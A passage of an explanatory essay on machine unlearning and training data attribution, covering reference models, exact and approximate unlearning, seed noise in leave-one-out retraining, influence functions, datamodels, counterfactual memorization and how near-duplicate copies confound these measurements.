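# What It Means for a Model to Have Never Seen a Piece of Data

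## The imagined model and the choices that define it

Suppose a writer asks a company to make its language model behave as if one of her articles had never been in the training data. To judge whether the company has done so, someone has to compare the model with the one that the same training would have produced without the article, which researchers call a reference model. The reference model usually does not exist, because making it would mean repeating a very expensive training run, but it still defines what "never seen" means.

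As often happens on the web, two other sites reposted her article, one of them with a few words changed. A columnist quoted three paragraphs, and an encyclopedia entry summarises the findings in entirely different words. If the company deletes the original page and retrains the model, the new training data will still contain most of the article's facts and many of its sentences.

People in several fields need to know what a model would be like if it had never seen certain data. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover trained models as well as stored records, though this reading is disputed. In a copyright case, a company may want to argue that its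 model would have produced the same passage without training on the plaintiff's book. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, measures ability only if the questions and answers were not in the training data. A developer who removes texts about dangerous pathogens from the training data wants to know what the model can still do.

### How training works, and why it could have gone otherwise

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The corpus is the collection of documents used for training, split into tokens. Training starts from random weights. The training program takes a batch of passages from the corpus, checks how much probability the model gave to each token that came next, and adjusts all the weights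 slightly to raise those probabilities. It then repeats this with another batch.

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 300 billion tokens used to train the Pythia models, a family built for research. A program shuffles the documents, joins them end to end and cuts the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens. Each training step uses a batch of 1,024 sequences, and training stops after 143,000 steps. An article of 1,500 tokens would fill most of one sequence and so be used in one of those steps, or perhaps two if a cut split it.

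Even one training step on the article is hard to undo. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) points out that every later step starts from weights the article has already changed. The sure way to undo it is to retrain without the article, starting either from weights saved before the model trained on it or from scratch.

Training also involves chance, through a seed from which the program derives its random choices, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data. Training on the same corpus with another seed gives different weights and often different answers. Pythia models of a given size, for example, had similar average scores across seeds but agreed only moderately on individual questions. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark accuracy varied widely even when only the starting weights changed, while in *Pretraining Representation Lottery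 Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), what mattered was the combination of starting weights and data order. Bourtoule and colleagues add that even two runs with the same seed can diverge, because training often runs on parallel hardware without strict synchronisation.

If the company reused its original seed and left out the article, the result would in effect be a fresh draw from a population of reference models, rather than *the* model that never saw the article. The population consists of all the models that training without the article could have produced. Shuffling a list that is one document shorter will generally give a different order. Even if the order held, removing the article's 1,500 tokens from the joined-up text would move every cut after them.

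### The formal definition

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, who would like to keep the word "unlearning" for this meaning alone, set the definition out as follows. D is the training corpus. F is the forget set, the exact list of items to remove, and D \ F is everything in D that is not in F. Train is the whole training procedure, random choices included. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, a reference model M is one draw from what Train can produce on the reduced corpus:

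M ~ Train(D \ F)

Unlearning is a procedure that takes F and a model already trained on D, and returns a changed model U. It is exact if U and M have the same probability distribution, meaning that the two processes are equally likely to produce any given kind of model. Exactness is therefore a property of the procedure, since a single model has no distribution to compare. A model's weights also prove little about which data it was trained on. Bourtoule and colleagues observe that the same data can produce different weights, and that different data can produce the same weights.

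Approximate unlearning allows some slack. Yoon and colleagues leave open how to measure it, but the most common form is a pair of inequalities that must hold for every set S of possible models:

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M ∈ S] + δ

Pr[M ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

S could be all the models that respond to the first sentence of the writer's article by producing its second sentence. Pr[U ∈ S] is the chance, over all the random choices, that the unlearned model is in S. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two chances; when ε is 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105. Delta (δ) allows a small additional difference, which is useful for rare events where a limit on the ratio alone would be too strict. When ε and δ are both zero, the two chances must be equal, which is exact unlearning.

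Suppose that 1 percent of reference models produce the second sentence, and take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001. The unlearning procedure must then return a model that produces the sentence in about 0.8 to 1.2 percent of runs. A company that blocked the sentence completely would fall below the lower limit, since a few models that never saw the article produce the sentence anyway, by luck or because the columnist quoted it.

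In practice, the inequalities serve more as an ideal than as a test. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, by Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, acknowledges that the ε and δ achieved by fast approximate methods are generally unknown. Researchers compare a handful of measurements instead.

### Where the standard came from

Judging a changed model against a retrained one is older than today's language models. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) dealt with recommendation engines, spam filters and malware detectors. It called unlearning complete if the changed system gave the same prediction as a retrained one on every possible input, and estimated completeness as the share of test inputs on which the two agreed. Retraining one malware detector took more than a day, while subtracting the unwanted sample from a few stored sums took under a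 second and produced a detector that matched the retrained one on every test input.

Cao and Yang knew that a randomised algorithm can produce different models from the same data, and they accepted agreement with any one of the retrained models. This test is lenient because, if one retrained model in a million reproduced the writer's second paragraph, a company could deliver that model every time and still pass.

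In *Making AI Forget You* (2019), Ginart, Guan and colleagues proposed a definition that rules this out by requiring the whole distribution to match. Their starting point was an email in which UK Biobank, a store of genetic and medical records from half a million people, reported that some participants had withdrawn. After a deletion, they wrote, the model should be "as if this training point had never been seen". They also noted that any learning algorithm can meet this standard by retraining from scratch, so the problem is how much computation deletion takes. The approximate version comes from the same paper. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) adopted it, with a measure of closeness modelled on differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of a computation.

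In Bourtoule and colleagues' framing, a company must produce a model that "could plausibly have been trained" without a user's data, and must convince the user that it has. Their method, SISA, splits the corpus into separate shards, trains a full-sized model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. To delete an item, the company retrains only the model whose shard held it. The result is exact relative to an unusual Train, since the reference model is also a set of voting models, each trained on only a fraction of the corpus. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, SISA lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. The writer would get a model equivalent to one SISA made without her article, but it may be quite unlike what ordinary training would have made.

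Language models make Train harder to specify, because developers train them in stages, first on a general corpus and then on smaller sets for following instructions, refusing dangerous requests and so on. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that the retraining standard assumes only the data matter, not the order of the stages. They trained copies of the same models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied identical unlearning to one of the datasets. The resulting loss on a school mathematics test differed by more than 20 percent between orders, and unlearning was slowest when the forget set had come last. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the predictions of two models with different training histories can diverge exponentially during unlearning. Their results cover only methods that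 use the forget set alone, and they assume a single reference model for all the histories. One response is to include the order of the stages in Train, so that each history has its own reference models.

### Four choices the definition leaves open

The definition gives an answer once someone has chosen F, Train and a measure of closeness, but it doesn't specify how to choose them. For the writer's article, that leaves four decisions to make.

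One choice is which texts count as the target, the data whose absence is in question. One of the reposted copies is an exact duplicate, and the other, with a few words changed, is a near-duplicate. The encyclopedia summary is closer to a semantic duplicate, a text with the same content in other words. Ginart and colleagues define deletion for a numbered item in a dataset, so a verbatim repost under another number stays. Yoon and colleagues accept that if the information remains in the data left after deletion (D \ F), a retrained model should be able to answer from it, and so should a properly unlearned one. The writer may feel that this misses the point of her request, but a wider target would include other people's work, starting with the columnist's own sentences around the quotation. Bogen and colleagues call such boundaries "difficult, if not arbitrary", and give the example of someone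 who wants their photographs removed. It is unclear whether that request covers family pictures, or pictures in which the person stands in the background.

Removing text also leaves a gap in the training run. Bourtoule and colleagues advise keeping all other training settings the same, but with a smaller corpus the company can't keep both the number of passes through the data and the number of steps. It can keep the passes and train the model on fewer tokens, or keep the steps and fill the gap with repeated or new text. For one article among 300 billion tokens, the choice scarcely matters, because the run could end a fraction of a step early or some other article could appear twice. It would matter if the request covered everything a large newspaper had ever printed. A model trained on fewer tokens might write worse news reports just because it had trained less. Repetition would strengthen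 the model's memory of the repeated text, and new text might include another account of the same events.

The company also has to decide which run, or how many, will stand for the result. One retrained model may complete the article's opening line when nine others do not, and a company that trained only the odd one out would come to the wrong conclusion in good faith. The same trouble affects tests of unlearning methods. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, found that researchers commonly start from a single trained model and repeat only the unlearning. If there are I trained models and J unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average score is

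(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

where σ²_train is the variance due to the training seed and σ²_unlearn the variance due to the unlearning run. More unlearning runs shrink only the σ²_unlearn part. In their image experiments, with 75 training seeds and ten unlearning runs for each, the training seed was the larger source of variation for most methods. The models retrained from scratch varied less, which is some comfort to anyone who can afford only a few of them. Developers of the largest models may not be able to afford even one. Yoon and colleagues would then accept a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy saved before F entered training, provided that researchers name it and state what it fails to capture.

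The last choice is what to compare. The company could check whether its model recites the article's paragraphs, whether it answers questions about the events, how much probability it gives to the article's exact wording, or how close its weights are to those of a reference model. These measures can easily disagree. A model that produces nonsense whenever the writer's name comes up will score perfectly on not reciting her, but it will also fail some questions that a true reference model gets right because it was trained on the encyclopedia entry. A lower score is therefore not always better. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, made a broader comparison. They had the unlearned model and the reference model each generate text, then measured how probable each model's output was under the other. Methods with nearly perfect scores on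 the usual tests did not match the reference model on this one, and many left the model further from the reference than it was before unlearning.

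## Removing one example and retraining many times

Suppose now that nobody has reposted, quoted or summarised the writer's article, so it appears only once in the corpus. The forget set is then a single item, which is the simplest case of removal, and the main remaining difficulty is chance.

The leave-one-out effect of an example is the change in a model's behaviour when someone removes that example and retrains. To put a number on it, the company needs a measurement q, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer to a question about the article's events. Let A be a model trained on the full corpus D, and M a reference model trained without the article z. Then

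effect of z = E[q(A)] − E[q(M)]

where E is the average over all the training runs that different seeds could produce. The more common definition leaves out the averages and subtracts one run's result from another's, as though each corpus led to exactly one model.

### How seed noise hides a small effect

In an invented example, models trained with the article give the correct answer a probability of 62 percent on average, and models trained without it give 60 percent, an effect of two percentage points. The probability varies across seeds with a standard deviation of ten points. If the company trains one model of each kind, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 14 points (10 × √2), seven times the effect. In 44 percent of such comparisons, the model trained without the article will give the correct answer a higher probability.

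Averaging helps, but slowly. With n runs on each side, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/n) points, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. If the results follow a bell curve, the company can expect this:

| Runs on each side | Standard error | Chance of getting the direction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 points | 44% |
| 50 | 2.0 points | 16% |
| 200 | 1.0 point | 2% |
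| 800 | 0.5 points | under 0.01% |

With 200 runs on each side, the effect is twice the standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. An experiment of that size would still miss the threshold about half the time. The company would need nearly 400 runs on each side to reach it four times out of five. An effect a tenth as large, which may be more realistic for one article among 300 billion tokens, would require a hundred times as many runs.

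Training in pairs, with the same starting weights and data order for both models, can reduce the number of runs needed. If the results within a pair have a correlation of 0.9, then 20 pairs measure the average difference as precisely as 200 independent runs of each model. Pairing helps only while the two runs stay similar, and small differences tend to grow during training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to as much disagreement between runs as changing the whole seed. Jordan found that the result depended on how long training lasted.

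Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often noise hides the effect of a single image. They used very small datasets, one with 150 training pictures of handwritten digits and one with 500 colour photographs, so that they could test every pair of training image and test image. For each removal, they compared 50 models trained with the image and 50 trained without it. Each set of 50 consisted of five late checkpoints from each of ten runs. They computed a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the image had no effect.

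When the starting weights varied, the average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Fixing the starting weights and varying only the batches lowered the average to 0.025 for the digits but only to 0.49 for the photographs. Larger models were noisier. On the digits, with fixed starting weights, replacing a two-layer network with a much bigger one raised the average from 0.025 to 0.79.

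These results don't show that most images had no effect. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so 50 models from ten runs carry less information than 50 from separate runs, and the table above suggests that even 50 separate runs can be too few. In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues also found a minority of pairs in which the effect stood out clearly from the noise, and they advised researchers to rely on attribution only for those pairs.

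### Estimating the effect without retraining

Nobody can retrain a large model hundreds of times for each example, so most research on training data attribution, which estimates how a model's behaviour depends on particular training examples, starts from models that already exist. The best-known method, influence functions, comes from 1970s statistics. It calculates how the best-fitting model would shift if the article's weight in training were reduced very slightly, then extends that shift in a straight line to zero weight.

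The derivation is short, and Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, set it out in full. Write θ for the model's weights and L(θ) for its average loss over the N training examples, where loss measures how badly the model predicts. Let ℓ(θ) be the loss on the article alone. Taking an amount w of weight away from the article gives a new training loss:

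L(θ) − w · ℓ(θ)

When w is 0 the article counts in full, and when w is 1/N it is gone. At the lowest point of this loss the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇L(θ) − w · ∇ℓ(θ) = 0

where ∇ stands for the slope with respect to all the weights. As w grows, θ has to move to keep the equation true. Differentiating with respect to w at w = 0 gives the rate at which it moves:

dθ/dw = H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ)

H, the Hessian, records how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small push moves the weights a long way. Multiplying by 1/N gives the predicted shift for full removal, and multiplying again by the slope of the measurement q gives the predicted change in the model's behaviour:

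change in q on removal ≈ (1/N) · ∇q(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ)

A model with a single weight, θ, shows how accurate the straight-line approximation is. If the training data are the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30, and the loss on each is half its squared distance from θ, the best θ is the mean, 10. The slope of the loss on the number 30 is 10 − 30 = −20, and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 30 shifts θ by −20/5 = −4, to 6. The mean of the remaining four numbers is actually 5, so the prediction is off by 1. With a thousand numbers instead of five, the error would nearly vanish.

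The loss of a large neural network, however, has many low points, training usually stops before reaching any of them, and H is too big to compute exactly, so researchers use approximations. In Nguyen and colleagues' main digit experiment, the average scores from influence functions and two simpler methods matched the change in the model after one additional training step on the example, but did not correlate with the average effect of retraining.

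Bae, Ng and colleagues had already proposed an explanation in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They found that in neural networks the formula predicts the results of retraining from scratch poorly. It better predicts the results of adjusting the finished model to do worse on the removed example, with penalties for changing its predictions on the training data or moving its weights far. The adjusted model stays close to the original, so if the company's model answered the question about the article well because of a lucky seed, the adjusted model would probably keep that advantage. A reference model trained with a fresh seed would not.

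### Comparing distributions of runs

Mlodozeniec and colleagues give influence functions a better chance by changing what they have to predict, from a single retrained model to the whole population of reference models. Their distributional influence is

influence of z = Δ(distribution of q(A), distribution of q(M))

where Δ is any chosen measure of how far apart two distributions are. If Δ is the difference between the averages, the result is the leave-one-out effect as defined above. They also use the difference in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the results in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. For two equally large sets of runs, one can sort both sets of results and pair lowest with lowest, next with next and so on. The distance is then the square root of the average squared gap.

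Suppose four models trained with the article all give the correct answer a probability of 60 percent, while four trained without it give 40, 40, 80 and 80 percent. The averages are equal, so the mean influence is zero, but the Wasserstein distance is 20 points because removing the article made the results vary between models. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal shifted the average only modestly but made the retrained models disagree much more. The choice of Δ also changes which data look important. When they ranked random subsets of a training set by influence, only about half of the top tenth by mean were also in the top tenth by Wasserstein distance, and about a tenth were also in the top tenth by variance.

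The measured Wasserstein distance will almost always be above zero, even when an example has no effect, because two finite sets of runs on the same corpus almost never match exactly. A fair test needs a control comparison between two sets of runs that both included the example.

The change of target also gives influence functions a new justification. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, one can train many models on the full corpus, add the predicted shift to each, and get approximately a sample from the population of reference models. Each shifted model still lies close to its original, as Bae and colleagues described, but the collection can have roughly the right distribution. Exact unlearning is also defined by comparing populations rather than individual models. The proof allows the loss to have more than one minimum, but it requires training to run long enough,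 with shrinking steps, to settle at a local minimum. Training for language models generally stops well before that.

Their leave-one-out experiment used UCI Concrete, a public dataset on the strength of concrete mixes, and a small network with eight inputs. They removed single examples and retrained with many seeds, keeping the number of training steps the same. To predict the results, they used unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every step of a training run. It is more accurate than influence functions but takes much more computation. The correlation between predicted and actual results was close to zero for individual runs, but it rose when they averaged over seeds and approached 90 percent with hundreds of seeds for each removal. They chose the seeds for the full and retrained models independently, so the agreement did not come from shared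 seeds.

They write that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy," and the evidence for this network is good. The effects were real and predictable, though tiny compared with the noise. However, in the settings they tried, every method except unrolled differentiation did poorly at predicting changes in variance. A network for concrete is also very different from a language model, so the results may not carry over.

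People could disagree about which example matters more even if they knew both distributions perfectly. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case with two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by one point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing, so the average effect is the same. A developer who will retrain once should remove the first, since the gain is certain, while one who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

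Their own measure is how well an observer could tell, from the results, whether a run included the example. They prove that if training consists of many similar steps, a single number μ is enough to describe this. The observer's task is then equivalent to seeing one number and guessing which of two bell curves it was drawn from, where both curves have standard deviation 1 and their centres are μ apart. The observer would guess correctly about 52 percent of the time at μ = 0.1 and about 69 percent at μ = 1. That would restore a single ranking, but the proof concerns an observer who sees the outcome of every training step. Someone who sees only the finished model's answers may still have to choose between a small certain effect and a large unlikely one.

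### The same test on a language model

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran the largest leave-one-out test so far on a language model. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, for three passes over 1,024 Wikipedia passages. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each lacked one randomly chosen passage, for a total of 2,550 runs. They averaged each removed passage's effect on each of 487 test passages over the seeds.

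Li and colleagues paired the runs with and without the passage. To keep the data in the same order, they deleted the passage from its batch, which shrank from eight passages to seven, and left all the other batches unchanged. The reference model is therefore slightly unusual, because it was trained with a batch that was one passage short, but the comparison contains much less noise than it would if each run had its own shuffle.

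For each test passage, they ranked the 50 removals by measured effect and compared that ranking with the one influence functions predicted. The average correlation was 0.397 for their own method, which compresses the slopes to save storage, and 0.365 for an earlier one. Both are clearly better than chance, so the effect of removing a single passage is partly predictable in a language model of this size. Both are also far from 1, though some of the shortfall may be noise that 50 seeds did not remove. The small corpus also makes the method look better than it would on a larger one, because each of the 1,024 passages is about a thousandth of the training data.

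The effect of removing a group of examples is easier to detect. In a separate test, Li and colleagues removed 128 of the 232,585 passages in the full training set, choosing those their method ranked as most helpful for a given test passage. Average perplexity on the test passage, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose by 0.87. They needed only three random seeds to detect this, but they tried only ten test passages.

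### Learning about every example at once

Leave-one-out retraining is wasteful, because each run without an example gives information about that example alone. In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas, Park and colleagues spread the cost by training many models on random subsets of the data. They then fit a simple equation that predicts a model's output from the list of examples in its subset S:

q ≈ b + (sum of wᵢ over all examples i in S)

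Each wᵢ estimates how much example i adds. If a thousand models each train on a random half of the corpus, about 500 of them train on the writer's article and 500 do not, and the same is true of every other article. The article's weight describes what it adds, on average, to corpora half the original size, which can differ from its effect on the full corpus, especially if near-duplicates are present.

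Random subsets have also become the standard way to test attribution methods. Researchers retrain on a number of subsets and calculate the correlation between the actual outputs and the predicted ones, known as the linear datamodeling score. Seed noise lowers the score even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out by how much. If ρ is the correlation without seed noise and R is the number of seeds for each subset, the observed correlation is

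ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

where λ is the variance from the seed divided by the variance from the choice of subset. They estimated λ at 3.43 for a network that classifies small photographs, 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for BERT, an older language model. In the photograph case, a perfect method tested with one seed per subset would score only 0.48, and five seeds would raise that to 0.77.

Training on more subsets with the same number of seeds can't fix this, because the noise lowers the correlation however many subsets there are. Vary and colleagues instead train at least two models on each subset, use the disagreement between them to estimate the noise, and subtract its contribution. In their tests, this reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs. The method corrects an attribution method's score, but it doesn't measure the effect of any particular article. The values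 of λ also come from subsets that differ in many examples. If only one example were removed, the variance due to the data would be far smaller and λ far larger.

### What stays the same from run to run

Averages over many outputs vary much less between training runs than single outputs do. Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed. One test image got the right label in 36 percent of runs, so its result, scored as 0 or 100, had a standard deviation of 48 points. Accuracy over the whole test set had a standard deviation of 0.15 points.

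The reason is that the errors were nearly independent. A second picture got the right label in 60.7 percent of runs, and both were right in 21.8 percent, almost exactly the 22.0 percent expected if they were independent. Over thousands of pictures, good and bad luck cancel out. The remaining variation came mostly from which pictures happened to be in the test set. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would vary by only 0.033 points, and a seed that did unusually well on one half of the test set did no better than average on the other.

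One exception was BERT-large. When fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, it had an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points on unlimited similar data, ten times that of the smaller BERT-base. Image classifiers also varied more on pictures unlike their training data. A classifier trained mainly on photographs varied by 0.26 points on sketches, compared with 0.03 on ordinary test pictures.

If training is stable, the company may need only one or two retrained models to see whether deleting the article affects general accuracy. But it needs many to learn how reference models would answer one question about the article.

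The retrained models of Lanyon and colleagues also varied little between training seeds, unlike some of the unlearned ones. One unlearning method's accuracy on the forgotten pictures had a standard deviation of about 21 points between seeds. They calculated that estimating that accuracy to an interval one point wide would take about 7,000 seeds. But they removed whole classes of pictures and measured average accuracy, which is an easier case than measuring one article's effect on one answer. A classifier trained without any pictures of a class will hardly ever use that label, whatever its seed, so part of the retrained models' stability comes from the task.

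Averages can also hide a failure. Suppose an unlearning method always returns a model that gets Jordan's first picture wrong and another picture right, while reference models vary on both. Its total accuracy could still match theirs. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, in *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), avoid this problem by comparing the distribution of outputs separately for each input. They train many models without the forget set and run the unlearning method many times. For each input, they record every model's margin, which is how strongly it favours the correct label over the others. They then compare the retrained models' histogram of margins with the unlearned models' using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If 36 percent of retrained models get a picture right, about 36 percent of the unlearned ones should as well.

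This test is stricter than the one Cao and Yang accepted, which required agreement with a single retrained model. It still checks one input at a time, so it could miss a method that produces the right range of answers to each question but combines them in ways no reference model would. Georgiev and colleagues also use datamodels to do the unlearning. They predict a retrained model's output on each input, then fine-tune the existing model to match those predictions.

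### When removal changes what comes next

Everything so far assumes that removing one example leaves the rest of the corpus unchanged. But some systems collect their training data as they learn. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model tries actions or answers, receives scores for them and trains on the results. An early example affects what the model does next, and therefore which examples it collects later.

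Suppose a program chooses between two headlines for a news site. It shows headline A to one reader, who ignores it, and headline B to another, who clicks. From then on it shows B to everyone, and after a hundred readers it has one record for A and 99 for B. The first reader then asks the site to delete their record. If the site deletes it and retrains the program on the rest, the program still has 99 records for B and will go on preferring it. If the program could start over without that reader, it might show A to someone else, who clicks, and end up with mostly records for A.

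Either model could be described as never having seen the first reader. The first is trained on the same log with one line removed, which is what D \ F means and what influence functions estimate for a fixed dataset. The second comes from repeating the whole process, including data collection, so the corpus itself depends on chance and on the deleted record. The site can produce the first model by ordinary retraining. To produce the second, it would need new readers or a simulation of how they would have behaved, and a simulated result would depend on the simulation's accuracy.

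## When near-copies stay in the training data

Now suppose that one other site reposted the writer's article word for word, and that a model can recite the opening paragraph if and only if its training data includes at least one of the two copies. We score a recital as 1 and a failure as 0, and ignore seed noise.

If the company removes only the writer's page and retrains, the score stays at 1, so the leave-one-out effect of her page is zero. The same is true of the repost. Removing both takes the score from 1 to 0. Someone who added up the effects of single pages would therefore conclude that the recital had no source.

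Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination. In a standard example, two people throw stones that hit a window at the same moment, and either stone alone would have broken it. Under the simplest counterfactual test, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, so neither throw counts as a cause. One common reply is that the two throws together are the cause. Another is to ask what each throw would have done if the other person had not thrown. Both replies have counterparts in machine learning, but applying them to a corpus of millions of pages requires first finding the copies and deciding how much two texts can differ and still count as copies.

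### Counterfactual memorization

The second reply, in statistical form, is close to a measure that Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, introduced for text. For a training example x,

mem(x) = E[q(Train(S)) when S contains x] − E[q(Train(S)) when S lacks x]

S is a random subset of the corpus, and q is the model's performance on x itself. Zhang and colleagues measured q as the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them.

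They estimated this from models trained on random subsets, as with datamodels, but without fitting an equation. For each example, they took the average performance of the models trained with it and subtracted the average of those trained without it. For each of three corpora, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so for any document, roughly 100 models were trained with it and 300 without it.

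A model that lacked the writer's page may still have trained on the repost. If each subset contains a fraction r of the corpus, this happens with probability r, and the score of her page is 1 − r. With k copies that are each sufficient, it is (1 − r) multiplied by itself k − 1 times:

| Copies in the corpus | Score, models trained on quarters | Score, models trained on halves | Effect of removing one copy from the full corpus | Effect of removing all copies |
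|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.004 | almost 0 | 0 | 1 |

So the score depends on the subset size chosen for the experiment as well as on the page and its copies. Smaller subsets separate the copies more often but are less like the full corpus.

Zhang and colleagues wanted repeated text to score low, so that they could separate the memorization of rare details from familiarity with common phrases. In a corpus of news articles, an item printed in capital letters scored 0.65, while two stock-option notices written from one template scored about 0.036. About 38,000 of the articles had at least one near-duplicate, and among these the correlation between the score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39.

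### The pages that deduplication missed

Developers usually try to remove copies before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, did this for C4, a corpus of 360 million web documents, with a method called MinHash. It starts by listing the 5-grams in each document, meaning every run of five consecutive tokens. The overlap between two documents is their Jaccard index:

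J = (5-grams found in both) / (5-grams found in either)

Comparing every pair of documents directly would take far too long. Instead, a hash function turns each 5-gram into a number, and the program keeps a signature made from the smallest numbers. Documents that share many 5-grams tend to have matching signatures. With the settings Lee and colleagues chose, a pair becomes a candidate with probability

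1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

A pair of documents has a 99 percent chance of becoming a candidate when J, their Jaccard similarity, is 0.8, a 30 percent chance when J is 0.7, and a less than 2 percent chance when J is 0.6. The program then checks each candidate pair's edit similarity. It divides the number of token edits needed to turn one document into the other by the length of the longer one, then subtracts the result from 1. A pair that scores above 0.8 counts as a match, and documents connected by a chain of matches go into the same group. Lee and colleagues found that about 3 percent of C4's documents were near-duplicates. Most groups were pairs, but one contained 250,933 documents.

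Even so, Zhang and colleagues easily found near-duplicates in the deduplicated corpus, such as placeholder pages from a site for school alumni. These pages were identical except for the name of a high school and a person's name, which appeared six times on each page. They differed just enough to fall near the threshold. Four of them had memorization scores between 0.021 and 0.037, meaning that training on a page improved a model's accuracy on that page by only two to four percentage points. Models trained without that page could still learn the template from the others.

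### Five versions of the same answer

A low score can therefore mean that models hardly memorize a text, or that they memorize it from its copies. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, built a dataset that let them tell these cases apart. They took 1,000 question-and-answer records from the public Natural Questions collection and added another 100 questions in five versions each, for 1,500 records in all. One version had the true answer, and the other four had that answer with one token replaced by a random one.

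They fine-tuned GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, 1,000 times, each time on a random half of the records. From these runs they estimated the effect of every record on every other:

influence of x on y = E[loss on y, models without x] − E[loss on y, models with x]

When x and y are the same record, this is self-influence, which is counterfactual memorization measured by loss instead of accuracy. To see what a model would recite, they also put each question to a model trained on all 1,500 records and compared its reply with the true answer using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short runs of words two texts share.

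| Average for | Self-influence | BLEU overlap with the true answer | Top-1 influence margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique records | 1.410 | 0.070 | 9.105 |
| Records with five versions | 0.495 | 0.363 | 1.292 |

The model had memorized records with five versions about a third as strongly as unique records, as measured by self-influence. But its replies overlapped with the true answers five times as much for the records with five versions. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, the model named the wrong inventor and the wrong decade, then gave the next two sentences of the true answer word for word. A company that used self-influence to decide which records to check for leaks would start with the unique ones, which leaked less.

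The five versions explain both results. The model trained on nearly the same text five times as often, so it reproduced more of it. A model without one version had also usually trained on others. Because each model trained on a random half of the data, 15 out of 16 models without a given version had at least one of the other four. If any one version had been sufficient alone, self-influence should have fallen to about 6 percent of its value for unique records, as in the table of copies above. It fell only to 35 percent, so each extra version still improved the model's predictions.

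The last column shows how to recognise such cases. A record's top-1 influence margin is the largest influence on it divided by the second largest. For a unique record, the largest influence is normally its own and far exceeds any other, so the margin is high. Near-duplicates also influence the record strongly, which lowers the margin. If the record's influence on itself is 0.5 and that of an altered version is 0.4, the margin is 1.25.

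Meeus and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using 1,000 classifiers trained on random subsets of 20,000 images. They considered only pictures with above-average self-influence, because a margin means little when no picture has much influence. The picture with the lowest margin had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another picture had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The two were visibly near-duplicates, as were the pairs with the next lowest margins.

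The margin can thus reveal copies that nobody planted or searched for. It doesn't measure how much the whole group contributes, though the same runs could give a rough estimate. By chance, about 31 of the 1,000 language models would have trained on none of a question's five versions, and their average loss could stand in for a reference model's loss.

### How much an altered copy counts

Reposts on the web often differ by more than one token. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how quickly a copy's effect fades as more of its tokens are changed. They generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens and inserted each one ten times into a public-domain book. They left one copy exact and replaced a fixed number of tokens in the other nine, at different positions each time. They then fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books.

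Next, they tested whether the model's loss could distinguish these 100 passages from 100 it had not trained on. The AUC is the probability that such a test ranks a random trained-on passage above a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

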